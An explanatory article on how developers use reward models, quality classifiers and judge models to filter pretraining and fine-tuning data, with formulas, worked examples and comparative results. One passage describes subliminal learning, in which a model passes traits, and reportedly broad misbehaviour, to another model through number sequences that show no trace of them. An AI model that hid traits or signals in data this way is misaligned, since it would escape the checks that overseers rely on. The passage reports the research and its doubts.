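# Reward models and quality scores as filters for AI training data

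## Training data, quality scores and reward models

A language model is a program that continues text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gains most of its ability by repeatedly predicting the next token in a very large collection of text called the corpus. To build the corpus, developers gather far more text than they need, score each piece with another model, and keep the pieces that score well. The scoring model therefore strongly influences what the new model learns.

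Training starts with pretraining, the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict each next token in the whole corpus. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes pretraining a single model on 23.8 trillion tokens, drawn from 13.7 trillion distinct tokens with some sources repeated. Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller set, often prompts (what a user types) paired with good responses. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that the stages differ in what counts as the right answer. In pretraining it is the token that came next in the text, while in fine-tuning it may be a response that somebody has written or picked, or only a ranking that puts one response above another.

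The stages also call for different data. Xie argues in *What is data quality?* that pretraining data should be broad, because developers do not yet know everything they will want from the model, and harsh selection may stop some abilities from ever appearing. Later training draws out particular behaviours, so good examples are easier to define. A bad filter probably does more lasting harm in pretraining, since a small fine-tuning set can hardly restore whole subjects that the filter removed.

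### Rules and learned scores

Most pretraining text comes from the web, but much of the web is useless for training because it consists of duplicates, menus, advertisements and strings of random characters. Reflection's team started with 245 billion raw pages, and removing exact copies left 97 billion. The team handled non-English pages separately, and the remaining pages contained 111 trillion tokens. Removing near-copies reduced that to 52.7 trillion, hand-written rules reduced it to 19.5 trillion, and learned scores reduced it to 9.7 trillion, just under 9% of the 111 trillion.

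A hand-written rule is a test that a programmer can state in one line. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists typical ones: keep a document only if it has between 50 and 100,000 words, only if its average word is 3 to 10 characters long, or only if duplicates make up no more than 30% of its lines. Such rules take little compute, and anyone can read them and object to them. They can also remove most of a dataset. Filters of this kind, together with a language filter, reduced the pool of web documents for *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, from 252.6 billion to 38.7 billion.

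But rules measure the surface of a text, so a fluent 400-word advertisement can pass every test above. *FLUX* (2026), on a pipeline for cleaning web text, concludes that rules alone cannot remove writing that is well formed but has little content, and that this usually takes a model. Rules can also remove good text that looks odd. When Reflection's team applied a standard set of rules to the mathematics, code and science pages it had chosen to keep, the rules would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in each domain, about 1.8 trillion in all. That figure depends on the team's own judgment of which pages were worth keeping, but it is too large to be explained by a few doubtful cases.

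A quality score is a number that estimates how valuable a text is for training. It comes from a model that has learned from examples, rather than from a test written by a programmer. A quality filter keeps the texts that score high enough and drops the rest. The share of candidate texts it keeps is the kept fraction, k. A developer can set a score threshold, which determines k, or choose k and keep that share of texts from the top of the ranking. In Reflection's last filtering stage, k was about 0.5 overall and 0.45 for general English pages. These figures are shares of tokens, while the Olmo 3 figures are shares of documents, and the two measures differ when a filter keeps long and short documents at different rates.

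Xu and colleagues call an example high-quality, for a given training run, if using some of the training budget on it improves the result the developer wants. By that definition, quality depends on the goal, the model and what the model has already learned. An introduction to algebra could be valuable early in training and worthless later. No one can compute this for billions of documents, so developers approximate it with rules and separate scoring models, which give a text the same score whichever model will be trained on it.

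### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

A reward model learns from comparisons or ratings to score a response to a prompt by how much people, or another model acting as judge, would prefer it. Developers mostly use reward models to fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers can also use the scores to filter fine-tuning data, keeping only the highest-scoring responses.

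Most reward models learn from comparisons because people find these easier to give than marks. Zhao's example is a rater who cannot say whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but is quite sure which of two responses is better. To get from such choices to a number, developers borrow a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, sets it out, each item has a hidden strength p, and item a beats item b with probability p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)). Writing each strength as e raised to a score r turns this into the usual form. For a prompt x and two responses a and b:

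P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Suppose the reward model scores response a at 2.0 and response b at 1.0. The difference is 1.0, and σ(1.0) = 1 / (1 + 0.368) = 0.73, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers a is 73%. Equal scores would give 50%, and a gap of about 2.2 would give 90%.

Training fits the scores to the choices that raters made. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

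loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

and the training procedure minimises its average over all the comparisons. If the rater in the example chose a, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater chose b, it is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and the correction to the scores is larger too. The push on the gap between the scores is proportional to the probability that the model had given to the outcome that did not happen: 0.27 in the one case and 0.73 in the other. The machinery is modest. According to Lambert, the usual design takes an existing language model and adds a small layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a single number, and developers usually go through the comparisons only once, to avoid overfitting.

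The formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 102.0 and 101.0 would give the same 73%, and Zhao shows that adding any amount to all the scores for one prompt, and a different amount for the next, doesn't change any predicted preference. The reward model learned to compare two responses to the same prompt. But a filter that keeps every response scoring above 1.5 also compares a response about cooking with one about tax law, and nothing in the loss puts those scores on a common scale. Such a cut-off may still work in practice, but the training objective doesn't guarantee it.

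### Document classifiers and judge models

Writers often confuse reward models with two other tools that produce quality scores. Document classifiers score web pages for pretraining. Judge models are general language models that developers prompt to rate or compare texts.

| Tool | What it reads | Where its standard comes from | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document classifier | A document on its own | Labelled examples: a reference set of good texts against ordinary web text, or ratings by a larger model | A score for the document |
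| Reward model | A prompt and a response | Comparisons or ratings of responses | A score, comparable mainly among responses to the same prompt |
| Judge model | Instructions and one or more texts | The instructions, plus whatever the model's own training left in it | A rating or a verdict, often with reasons |

A judge model needs no new training, only instructions. Lambert reprints a well-known set, with directions to consider factors such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and to ignore the length and order of the two answers. The need for that last direction suggests that length and order otherwise affect judges' ratings. The drawback of a judge is the computation required, since a large model must run on every text. Developers reduce this by using the judge's labels to train a smaller model. Reflection's team had a judge model label several hundred thousand documents, trained a small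 classifier on the labels, and ran the classifier over the rest. Such a classifier learns to approximate the judge's labels, including its systematic errors.

The names that papers give their filters are a poor guide to what kind of tool each one is. *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments* (2026) describes a "reward model" that is in effect a document classifier, since it reads a code file without a prompt and returns a number between 0 and 1. It is a small model that imitates the ratings of a much larger one at roughly a hundredth of the cost. The "RewardGate" in *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing fine-tuning data, is a judge model that rates each sample on up to seven qualities, such as honesty and depth, and the sample passes only if its average rating reaches a threshold. *FineInstructions* (2026) does much the same under a plainer name.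 A judge model rates machine-written pairs of instructions and answers from 1 to 5, and only pairs rated 4 or 5 stay in.

The confusion matters because findings about one tool may not hold for another. A reward model that predicts which of two chat responses people will choose may not be able to tell a useful web page from a useless one. From here on, "reward model" means only a model trained on comparisons or ratings to score responses to prompts, and "quality score" means the output of any of the three tools.

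### Judging text by quality and novelty

All of these tools can score a text without knowing who wrote it. The web now holds a great deal of text generated by language models, and these tools allow a simple policy for handling it, which is to keep any text that is good and adds something new, whether a person or a model wrote it. Formally, the filter keeps a text x if q(x) ≥ t and n(x) ≥ s, where q is a quality score, n measures novelty (how much x adds to what the corpus or the model already contains), and t and s are thresholds. The rival policy is to exclude all model-generated text, however well it scores.

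The novelty condition is needed because a quality score is computed for each text separately. Xie imagines that the web contains a million copies of its best document. A filter that picks the million highest-scoring documents would then return that document a million times. Removing duplicates solves this extreme case, but it doesn't help with a million texts that make the same point in different words, which a language model can easily produce.

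A quality score can leave out a text's origin because the text's usefulness lies in its content. In pretraining, a model learns from the sequence of tokens, and the same sequence produces the same update whether a person or a program wrote it. *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*, by the essayist Gwern Branwen, argues that machine-written text can add information to what earlier models had already read, for instance when a person has picked one output out of 1,024. It can also add computation, as when a model's chess commentary draws on a chess engine that searched far ahead. Branwen's earlier essay on image generators, *Model Collapse Won't Happen*, relies on the point that recognising a good sample is easier than making one. If so, selection can make the data better than the average output of the model that produced it. Branwen's *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, a proposed rule for an internet forum,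 applies a similar standard to posts, welcoming AI text if somebody has checked and improved it until it is worth reading and training on.

The more familiar of the two main worries is that the score is a proxy. Zhao describes a rater comparing two answers to a medical question and preferring the more cautious one to a shorter one that leaves out an important caveat. The label does not show how much caution and length each affected the choice, so the reward model has to estimate this from many such choices. Its estimates are least reliable for texts unlike those it was trained on. A policy that relies on the score inherits these errors, and they may build up if the selected text is used to train the next model, and perhaps the next scorer. Selection is also supposed to protect against model collapse, the loss of rare content and of quality when models train round after round on unselected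 model output, so errors in selection could weaken that protection.

The other worry is that the origin of training data may carry information that its content does not show. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had a model with some trait, such as a liking for owls, write sequences consisting only of numbers. A second model fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls as well. The 2026 *Nature* version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, reports that this happens even when the researchers remove references to the trait, and that broad misbehaviour can pass in the same way. Someone checking the numbers for references to owls would find none, but knowing which model wrote them would at least be a warning.

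It is not settled how far this result can be relied on. A summary from Nature Asia describes the teacher and student as copies of the same model, such as GPT-4.1 in both roles, and notes that the traits were simple and the mechanism is still unclear. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that explanation holds, the result is much less relevant to pretraining, where developers normally train all the weights.

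## How web documents are scored for quality

A reward model scores responses to prompts, but most web pages do not respond to a prompt. To score pages for pretraining, developers instead rely on a set of texts they already consider good, a judge model's ratings of single pages or choices between two pages, or evidence about which texts help a model learn. Most of these methods took their present form in 2024, and developers have since combined and refined them.

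Scoring methods can rate the same page differently. For example, a heating engineer's website might have a 600-word article on why a radiator stays cold at the bottom. It opens with a customer's question, explains in plain words how sludge settles and how to flush it out, and ends with an invitation to book a visit. The article is accurate and useful, but also informal and partly an advertisement.

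### Likeness to a reference set

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, set up a controlled test of filters called DCLM. Participants select from the same pool of web text, 240 trillion tokens in all, and train models with the same recipe, so differences in the results should come from the data. The filter that did best in the team's own comparison is a small classifier that measures how closely a page resembles a reference set. It works as follows:

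1. Collect about 200,000 reference texts and about 200,000 ordinary web pages.
2. Turn each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The team used fastText, a simple program that stores such a list for each word and each pair of neighbouring words, and averages the lists over the document.
3. Train a binary classifier, in effect a weighted sum of those numbers, to tell the two groups apart. Its output is the estimated probability that a document belongs with the reference texts.
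4. Run the classifier on every page, rank the pages by that probability and keep the top 10%.

Averaging discards nearly all word order, so the classifier can only detect which words and word pairs a page contains, and it cannot follow an argument or check a fact.

The choice of reference texts makes a large difference. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 team used sources such as Wikipedia and books. Li's team instead used OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers largely written by language models, and popular posts from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The team compared reference sets by training models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on 138 billion tokens each. It averaged each model's results over 22 tasks, on a scale where random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. The new reference set gave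 41.0, an approximation of GPT-3's gave 37.5, and Wikipedia alone gave 35.7. RefinedWeb, a public dataset filtered with rules and no classifier, gave 36.9, so a classifier with an unsuitable reference set may be no better than using no classifier.

Smaller models, with 1.4 billion parameters and 28.8 billion training tokens, scored 30.2 when the fastText filter was used and 27.5 with rules alone. Asking a language model whether each document was helpful gave 28.6, and keeping the pages that a small language model predicted most accurately gave 29.0. The team did not have the computing budget to repeat many runs with different random seeds, so a gap of half a point is weak evidence that one filter is better than another.

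Classifiers of this kind are very cheap to build and run, because the reference texts already exist, so nobody has to label anything, and fastText needs no graphics processors (GPUs). The MiniCPM team's *MiniCPM4* (2025), a report on a small open model, estimates that one server with 80 CPUs could score 15 trillion tokens in under 1,000 hours. These classifiers can also discard most of the documents they score. In DCLM, rules and the removal of duplicates left 13.7% of the original documents, and the classifier reduced that to 1.4%. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens of the remaining text, with some added mathematics and code, correctly answered 64% of the questions on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% but took about 6.6 times as much computation to train. That comparison tests the whole pipeline, though, not just the classifier.

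The radiator article would probably score well with the DCLM classifier. *Predictive Data Selection* (Shum, Huang and colleagues, 2025) works out how much each word moves that classifier's score. "Why", "Question:" and "Answer:" are among the words that raise it most, and "Posted" and "Comments" are among those that lower it most. If the article scores in the top 10%, it stays in the corpus. The same article on a blog, with a "Posted" line above it and forty comments below, might score too low to be kept.

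### Ratings from a judge model, copied into a small scorer

A judge model lets developers describe the text they want instead of collecting examples of it. The best-known case is FineWeb-Edu, a public dataset of 1.3 trillion tokens from 2024. Its developers had a large language model rate a sample of web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a small classifier to predict the ratings. They normally keep pages with a predicted rating of at least 3.

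The judge rates only a sample because rating every document would take too much computation. Training a model takes roughly 6 arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and processing a token without training takes roughly 2. Running a judge with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take as much computation as training a model of the same size on 5 trillion tokens. A developer with that much computation available would do better to use most of it for training.

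Kong, Gunter and Pang (2024), in *Large Language Model-guided Document Selection*, used a large model to label a small sample of web pages, then trained a small model to score the rest. The team, at Apple, began with 878 billion tokens of web text that other filters had already cleaned. They gave the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 up to 1,500 tokens from the middle of each of two million pages, which came to at most 3 billion tokens, or about 0.3% of the pool. Llama 2 answered yes or no to whether each page would be educational and engaging for a college student of science or the humanities. The small model learned to predict these answers and gave every page a score between 0 and 1. The team kept the top quarter, roughly the share of sampled pages that had received a yes.

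Copying loses some accuracy. Agreement with the judge was measured by F1, which combines the share of the judge's approved pages that the copy finds with the share of the copy's own approvals that are right. A perfect copy scores 1. A copy with 85 million parameters scored 0.78, and one with a billion scored 0.84. Language models with a billion parameters averaged 48.6 over nine tasks without the filter, 50.7 with the smaller copy and 51.4 with the larger one, so the smaller copy delivered about three quarters of the larger one's gain. At 7 billion parameters and up to a trillion training tokens, filtering with the larger copy raised the average only from 58.7 to 59.9, but MMLU rose from 30.0 to 35.5.

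Using a weak judge hurt results more than using a small copy. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 approved about 98% of pages, and a model trained on its selection scored 48.1, slightly lower than with no filtering. The stronger judge was also less sensitive to the wording of the question.

The MiniCPM team independently tested FineWeb-Edu against FineWeb, the larger dataset from which it was filtered, by training models with 1.2 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens each. The average score over nine tasks was 42.3 with FineWeb and 44.6 with FineWeb-Edu. Accuracy on easy science questions was 10.8 points higher with FineWeb-Edu, while accuracy on a test of common sense was 2.8 points lower, which is roughly what one would expect from a filter that selects for educational value.

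Scoring takes more compute than with fastText because the scorer is usually a small language model. *MiniCPM4* estimates that scoring 15 trillion tokens this way takes about 6,000 GPU hours.

The radiator article might well fail this filter, even though the DCLM classifier accepted the same text under a different criterion. A judge asked about college students could easily answer no, and one asked to rate educational value from 0 to 5 might give it a 2, because the explanation, though sound, belongs to no school subject and ends in a sales pitch. A threshold of 3 would then exclude the article.

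### Comparisons turned into a score

Raters often find it easier to compare two documents than to score each one, and judge models also seem to do better with comparisons. In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) ranked ten documents by writing style, then had GPT-3.5 rank them in two ways. When GPT-3.5 compared the documents in pairs, its ranking had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the team's, where 1 means an identical order. When it scored each document from 1 to 10, the correlation was 0.61. The gap is large, although ten documents is a very small test.

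The team then had GPT-3.5 compare 250,000 pairs of passages on four questions: which is better written, which has more facts and trivia, which has more educational value, and which requires more expertise. Judge models tend to favour one position, so the team presented every pair in both orders, collected several answers and averaged them. The result is a probability p that the judge picks passage B over passage A. A model with 1.3 billion parameters learned to give each passage a score s by minimising

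loss = −p log σ(s(B) − s(A)) − (1 − p) log σ(s(A) − s(B))

When p is 1, this is the same as the loss for a reward model. When the judge is divided, the loss is smallest at a particular gap between the scores. For example, if GPT-3.5 picks the radiator article over a shop's product list in 80% of its answers, the best gap is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, because σ(1.39) is about 0.8. The trained scorer agreed with the judge on more than 93% of the comparisons held back for testing.

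This scorer takes no prompt, whereas a reward model's scores are comparable mainly among responses to the same prompt. Wettig's team drew most of its training pairs at random from the whole corpus, so the scorer learns from comparisons between pages on unrelated subjects. That makes it more reasonable to rank the whole corpus by a single score, at least for the quality named in the question.

The team mostly drew documents with odds that depended on their scores, rather than using a fixed cut-off. The chance of picking document d is proportional to e^(s(d)/τ), where τ is a setting called the temperature. A τ near zero in effect keeps only the top scorers, and a very large τ gives every document nearly the same chance. Suppose the radiator article scores 0.5 for educational value after the team rescales the scores to a variance of 1. With τ = 2, it is e^0.25, or 1.28, times as likely to be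 drawn as a page that scores 0. A strict top-10% rule would reject it, since the cut-off would be about 1.3 if the scores followed a bell curve. Its score for writing style could easily be below zero, which would give it a poorer chance if the team selected for style instead.

The team trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens chosen from 260 billion. Random selection averaged 45.0 over ten tasks, and sampling by educational value with τ = 2 averaged 46.7. Selecting for writing style gave almost no gain, although it produced one of the best models at predicting ordinary text. Keeping only the top-scoring documents for educational value reduced the average to 40.2, but this result is in doubt. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DataMan*, ran a very similar experiment with the same scorer and got 46.7 from both the top-scoring documents and sampling, a disagreement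 that remains unexplained.

Scoring the 260 billion tokens took 514 hours on Nvidia H100 GPUs, more than twice the 200 or so that each training run required. At the same rate, 15 trillion tokens would take about 30,000 hours, though anyone can reuse the scores once they exist.

### Scores fitted to what helps training

Reference sets and judge models both begin with somebody's opinion of a good text. PreSelect, the method of Shum and colleagues, begins with the test results of existing models. The team took six Llama models with 7 to 65 billion parameters and ranked them by their average score on 12 benchmarks. It then measured how well each model predicted each page in a sample. The score of a page is the share of model pairs in which the better model on the benchmarks also predicts the page better:

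S(d) = (pairs in which the better model has the lower loss on d) / (all pairs)

Six models make 15 pairs. If the model that does better on the tests has the lower loss on a page in 12 of those pairs, the page scores 0.8. The team hypothesizes that if models that predict a page well also tend to do well on the tests, learning to predict such pages should improve a model's test performance.

The formula measures a correlation, so it doesn't show that training on a high-scoring page helps. The six models come from one family and differ greatly in size, so the score may partly pick out text that only larger models predict well. People also chose the 12 benchmarks, so a page can score well because it suits those particular tests.

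PreSelect used six models to score 900,000 pages, 300 from each of the 3,000 most common websites in the pool. A fastText classifier then learned to separate the roughly 200,000 highest-scoring pages from a similar number of the lowest, and selected 10% of the full pool. Running it at web scale takes about as much compute as running the DCLM classifier. The evidence for the method comes from training runs. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 30 billion tokens of the selected data beat one trained on random data by an average of 3.1 points over 15 benchmarks, and by 5.3 points on seven that the team calls representative. On those seven, it also beat a model trained on ten times as many randomly chosen tokens, 33.4 to 31.3. For 3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, the average score was 34.7 with random selection, 37.8 with the DCLM classifier and 39.5 with PreSelect.

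PreSelect's choices don't always match ordinary notions of quality. Wikipedia makes up 3.12% of the text it selects, compared with 0.36% under random selection, but the next three sites on the list carry fan fiction and erotic stories. Few people would include those in a reference set, and a judge rating educational value would presumably give most of them low scores.

*MiniCPM4* describes another way to use training results, which is to test the reference texts before building a classifier on them. The team assumes that texts which improve a language model are also good examples for a classifier. Training a new billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens to test each candidate set would take about 1,200 GPU hours, so the team trained one model on 1.1 trillion tokens and reused it. For each test, the model trains on another 10 billion tokens, with 30% from the candidate set and the rest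 from the usual mix. This takes about 110 GPU hours, and any improvement over training on the usual mix alone counts in the candidate set's favour.

The sets that passed the short training test included the DCLM reference texts, real educational materials, textbook-style writing by language models, and pages that a judge had scored above 4. The team trained a fastText classifier on these sets, then used the classifier's choices as examples for the next round. Reusing its choices could reinforce early mistakes, although the team checked classifiers with the same test before using them at scale. In the comparison of 1.2-billion-parameter models, the model trained on the selected English data scored 45.9 on average, against 44.6 for FineWeb-Edu and 42.3 for FineWeb.

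### Combining several criteria

Good writing and accuracy don't always occur together, so several teams score pages on more than one quality. These scores are hard to combine. Averaging gives them all equal weight, and requiring a good score on every quality discards a page for a single weakness. Wettig's team pooled the pages it had selected for each of its four qualities and got a result of 45.7, a point lower than with pages selected for educational value alone.

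Peng and colleagues collected the 2% of documents that were hardest for a language model to predict and the 2% that were easiest, and asked GPT-4 to explain why. They derived 13 criteria from its answers, including accuracy, coherence, originality and density of meaning. They added an overall score as a fourteenth, leaving GPT-4 to decide how to weigh the others. GPT-4 rated 35,700 documents from 1 to 5 on all 14 criteria, at a cost of $13,858, or about 39 cents each. Rating the team's whole corpus of 447 billion tokens this way, in pieces of 1,024 tokens, would have cost roughly $170 million. The team instead trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to imitate the ratings, and it matched GPT-4's overall score in 81% of test cases.

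Peng's team also defends single ratings against QuRating's comparisons. It points out that N documents need N ratings but N × (N − 1) comparisons, and that a judge has little basis for choosing between two texts of nearly equal quality. The first point overstates the number of comparisons QuRating needs, because a Bradley–Terry model can be fitted to a small sample of the possible pairs, and Wettig's team compared only 250,000. Peng's team makes a better argument when it says that QuRating needs 40 answers from the judge for each pair and each criterion.

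Models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 30 billion tokens of randomly chosen documents averaged 44.9 over ten tasks. Training on documents with an overall score of 5 instead raised the average to 49.1, higher than the 46.8 from random selection with 50% more data. The average rose with each step in the score, starting from 38.4 for documents rated 1, so the overall score is useful for ranking documents across its whole range.

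Zhuang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-rater*, learn the weights from training runs instead. Their 25 scores include simple statistics such as the number of sentences, likeness to Wikipedia and to books, the ratings from FineWeb-Edu and QuRating, and four new ratings for professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness. The combined score of a page is a weighted sum, and the procedure for choosing the weights has four steps:

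1. Draw a random set of weights, select the pages with the highest combined scores, and train a very small language model on them.
2. Measure that model's loss on a fixed validation set, and repeat with new weights a few hundred times. The team found 256 runs a good compromise.
3. Fit a statistical model that predicts the loss from the weights.
4. Use it to search a much larger number of weightings without further training, and average the best few.

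For models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 30 billion tokens, random data selection averaged 43.8 and the learned weighting averaged 47.0. A plain average of all 25 scores reached only 44.7. The best single score, QuRating's educational value, reached 46.2, so it provided most of the gain on its own. Xu and colleagues note that educational value also received the largest learned weight. At 7.2 billion parameters and 150 billion tokens, the learned weighting still beat random selection, averaging 55.2 against 52.1.

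Searching for the weights took less than 1% of the computation used to train the 1.3-billion-parameter model, but producing the ratings took about 1.4 times as much as that training run. A developer who needed just one small model would probably have done better to train it for longer. For a 3.3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, the ratings took 17% as much computation as the training, and the percentage would be far smaller for a large commercial model.

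### How the methods compare

Several of these teams tested one another's scorers, and the table gives the average scores. Each team used its own set of tasks, so the figures can be compared only within a row.

| Team | Parameters and training tokens | No learned selection | DCLM classifier | FineWeb-Edu | QuRating, educational value | The team's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shum and colleagues | 1 billion; 30 billion | 28.1 | 31.2 | 31.1 | – | 33.4 |
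| Zhuang and colleagues | 1.3 billion; 30 billion | 43.8 | – | 45.8 | 46.2 | 47.0 |
| Peng and colleagues | 1.3 billion; 30 billion | 44.9 | – | – | 46.7 | 49.1 |
| *MiniCPM4* | 1.2 billion; 100 billion | 42.3 | – | 44.6 | – | 45.9 |

In every row, the team's own method wins. People put more effort into their own method and choose tasks they care about, which is a reason to discount the last column somewhat, even if no one cheated. The columns for other people's methods are better evidence. FineWeb-Edu beats no learned selection by two to three points in three tests, and QuRating's educational score beats it by about two points in two tests. A modest gain from learned scores therefore looks solid at this size, but it is still unclear which score is best.

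DCLM and FineWeb-Edu show how hard it is to compare quality classifiers. Li and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 280 billion tokens, and their DCLM data scored 48.9 on their 22 tasks, against 41.9 for FineWeb-Edu. But the two datasets come from different pools and differ in more than the classifier. When Shum's team ran both classifiers on the same pool, the results were tied. The models in that test were much smaller and scored no better than chance on MMLU, where much of the difference between the datasets had appeared, so the tie doesn't settle which classifier is better either.

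Most current filtering uses methods that need little compute. Xu and colleagues, in their October 2026 survey, say that rules and separate scoring models are still the standard way to build large open corpora. Reflection's 2026 pipeline uses a small classifier trained to imitate a judge model, and the MiniCPM team reused the DCLM reference texts within a larger set. Research has moved towards signals from the model that is to be trained, or from a smaller stand-in. One method from 2025, AttentionInfluence, switches off the parts of a model that retrieve information from earlier in a text, and gives higher scores to documents on which the model's predictions worsen most. It needs no judge or labelled examples, and documents selected using a 1.3-billion-parameter model were also useful for training a 7-billion-parameter one. Other methods compute how each document would change the model's parameters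 and give higher scores to documents that would move the model towards a chosen goal. These scores can take into account what a model has already learned, but they require more compute and may have to be recomputed as training proceeds.

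## Choosing fine-tuning responses with a reward model

To build fine-tuning data, a developer can generate many responses to each prompt and keep only those that a reward model scores highly. The reliability of these scores depends on whether the developer is comparing responses to the same prompt or to different prompts.

### Best-of-n and pooled selection

In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n responses to each prompt, and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. With 1,000 prompts and n = 4, the developer keeps 1,000 of the 4,000 responses. The method compares scores only among responses to the same prompt.

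In pooled selection, the developer ranks the responses to all prompts together and keeps the top fraction, or keeps every response above a fixed score. The developer may end up keeping all four responses to some prompts and none to others. Pooled selection can be used on a dataset with only one response per prompt, while best-of-n needs several. It can also drop a prompt whose responses are all bad, whereas best-of-n always keeps one response per prompt.

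OpenDCAI's *RMFilter* (2025) describes a pooled filter in DataFlow, a toolkit for preparing training data. By default, the filter keeps a prompt-response pair if the reward model scores it between 0.2 and 0.8, so it removes the highest scorers as well as the lowest. In the documentation's example, the prompt asks how to find the greatest common divisor of five numbers in Python. The response contains no code and congratulates the user on a function they never supplied, yet it scores 0.70 and passes. One example doesn't establish how often this happens, but it shows that a score is hard to interpret on its own, because 0.70 might be the lowest score that any response to this prompt would get.

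### Why the loss does not fix the level of the scores

Most reward models learn from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, which is also the kind of comparison best-of-n makes. The Bradley–Terry loss uses only score differences, so it doesn't change if every score r(x, y) for a prompt x is shifted by an offset c(x) that depends only on the prompt. The best-of-n choices don't change either. No amount of this comparison data can therefore determine the offset.

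In pooled selection, the offset affects which responses are kept. Suppose one prompt asks why a radiator is cold at the bottom and another asks for a short poem. Each has three responses, and the developer keeps the top three of the six. The table shows how the selection changes with the poem prompt's offset.

| Response | Original scores | Poem scores raised by 1 | Poem scores lowered by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
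| Radiator 1 | 2.6, kept | 2.6, kept | 2.6, kept |
| Radiator 2 | 1.9, kept | 1.9 | 1.9, kept |
| Radiator 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4, kept |
| Poem 1 | 1.7, kept | 2.7, kept | −0.3 |
| Poem 2 | 1.2 | 2.2, kept | −0.8 |
| Poem 3 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 |

In every column, the predicted chance that a rater prefers Poem 1 to Poem 2 is σ(0.5), or 62%, and best-of-n keeps Radiator 1 and Poem 1. But pooled selection keeps one poem with the original scores, two with the raised scores and none with the lowered scores, where it keeps the worst radiator answer and drops the best poem. A fixed threshold of 1.5 would keep three, four and two responses respectively.

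Other kinds of training do determine the offset. If a reward model is trained to predict human ratings on a fixed scale, its loss increases when its scores for all of a prompt's responses are too high. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) keeps the comparisons but gives each choice an "outside option" with a fixed score of 0, so that a positive score means the response is acceptable. Its experiment used film reviews and simulated preferences, which are fairly different from real fine-tuning data.

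### Testing pooled selection

The argument above shows that the offsets could be wrong, but not that they are. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured how well reward models select from a pool in practice. Their protocol has four steps:

1. Collect responses to many prompts, each with a quality label from an outside source, such as a human rating.
2. Score all the responses and keep a fixed fraction from the top of the ranking. The main tests use k = 0.3.
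3. Calculate the average label of the responses kept.
4. Separately, measure how often the reward model correctly ranks two responses to the same prompt.

The main test pool came from HelpSteer, a public dataset, and had 378 prompts with four responses each. One person had rated each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. A second pool had 500 news articles with eight summaries each, labelled by how much of the key content each summary included. The third had 541 prompts with six responses each, and a program checked whether each response obeyed the instructions in its prompt.

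On HelpSteer, random selection would give an average human rating of 2.83, and selecting by the human ratings themselves would give 3.73. Selecting with six open reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters gave averages of 3.20 to 3.33, or roughly 40–55% of the possible gain. Choosing the highest-scoring responses from the whole pool can work better than choosing the highest-scoring response to each prompt (best-of-n). On one half of the prompts, best-of-n selection with ArmoRM, one of the six models, gave an average rating of 3.24, while taking its top 30% of the whole pool gave 3.40. The pooled set was slightly larger, but it could leave out prompts that had no good response.

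To find out whether better offsets would improve the selection further, the researchers trained their own reward models on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four rated responses each. For one prompt, let r_j be the score of response j, h_j its human rating, and e_j = r_j − h_j the error. The average squared error splits into two parts:

average of e_j² = average of (e_j − ē)² + (r̄ − h̄)²

A bar means the average over the prompt's responses. The first term depends only on how responses to the same prompt compare, and the second depends only on the prompt's offset. If two responses have ratings of 4 and 3 but scores of 2 and 1, the first term is zero and the second is 4.

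The researchers trained one version with both terms, one that replaced each prompt's average rating with that of another prompt, and one without the second term. They trained each version five times and tested it on 1,123 new prompts. These are the results for models with 1.7 billion parameters:

| Target for the prompt's average score | Pairs ranked correctly within a prompt | Average rating of the top 30% |
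|---|---|---|
| Correct average rating | 75.3% | 3.345 |
| Another prompt's average rating | 74.7% | 3.234 |
| None | 76.1% | 3.226 |
| (Random selection) | – | 2.850 |

The model trained without a target for the average was the best at ranking responses to the same prompt, but its pooled selection had the lowest average rating of the three. Training on the correct averages, rather than leaving them out, raised the rating of the selected responses by 0.118 points (interval 0.072 to 0.160). This is small on a scale from 0 to 4, but it increases the gain over random selection by almost a third. The difference was similar with 0.6 billion parameters, at 0.095 points.

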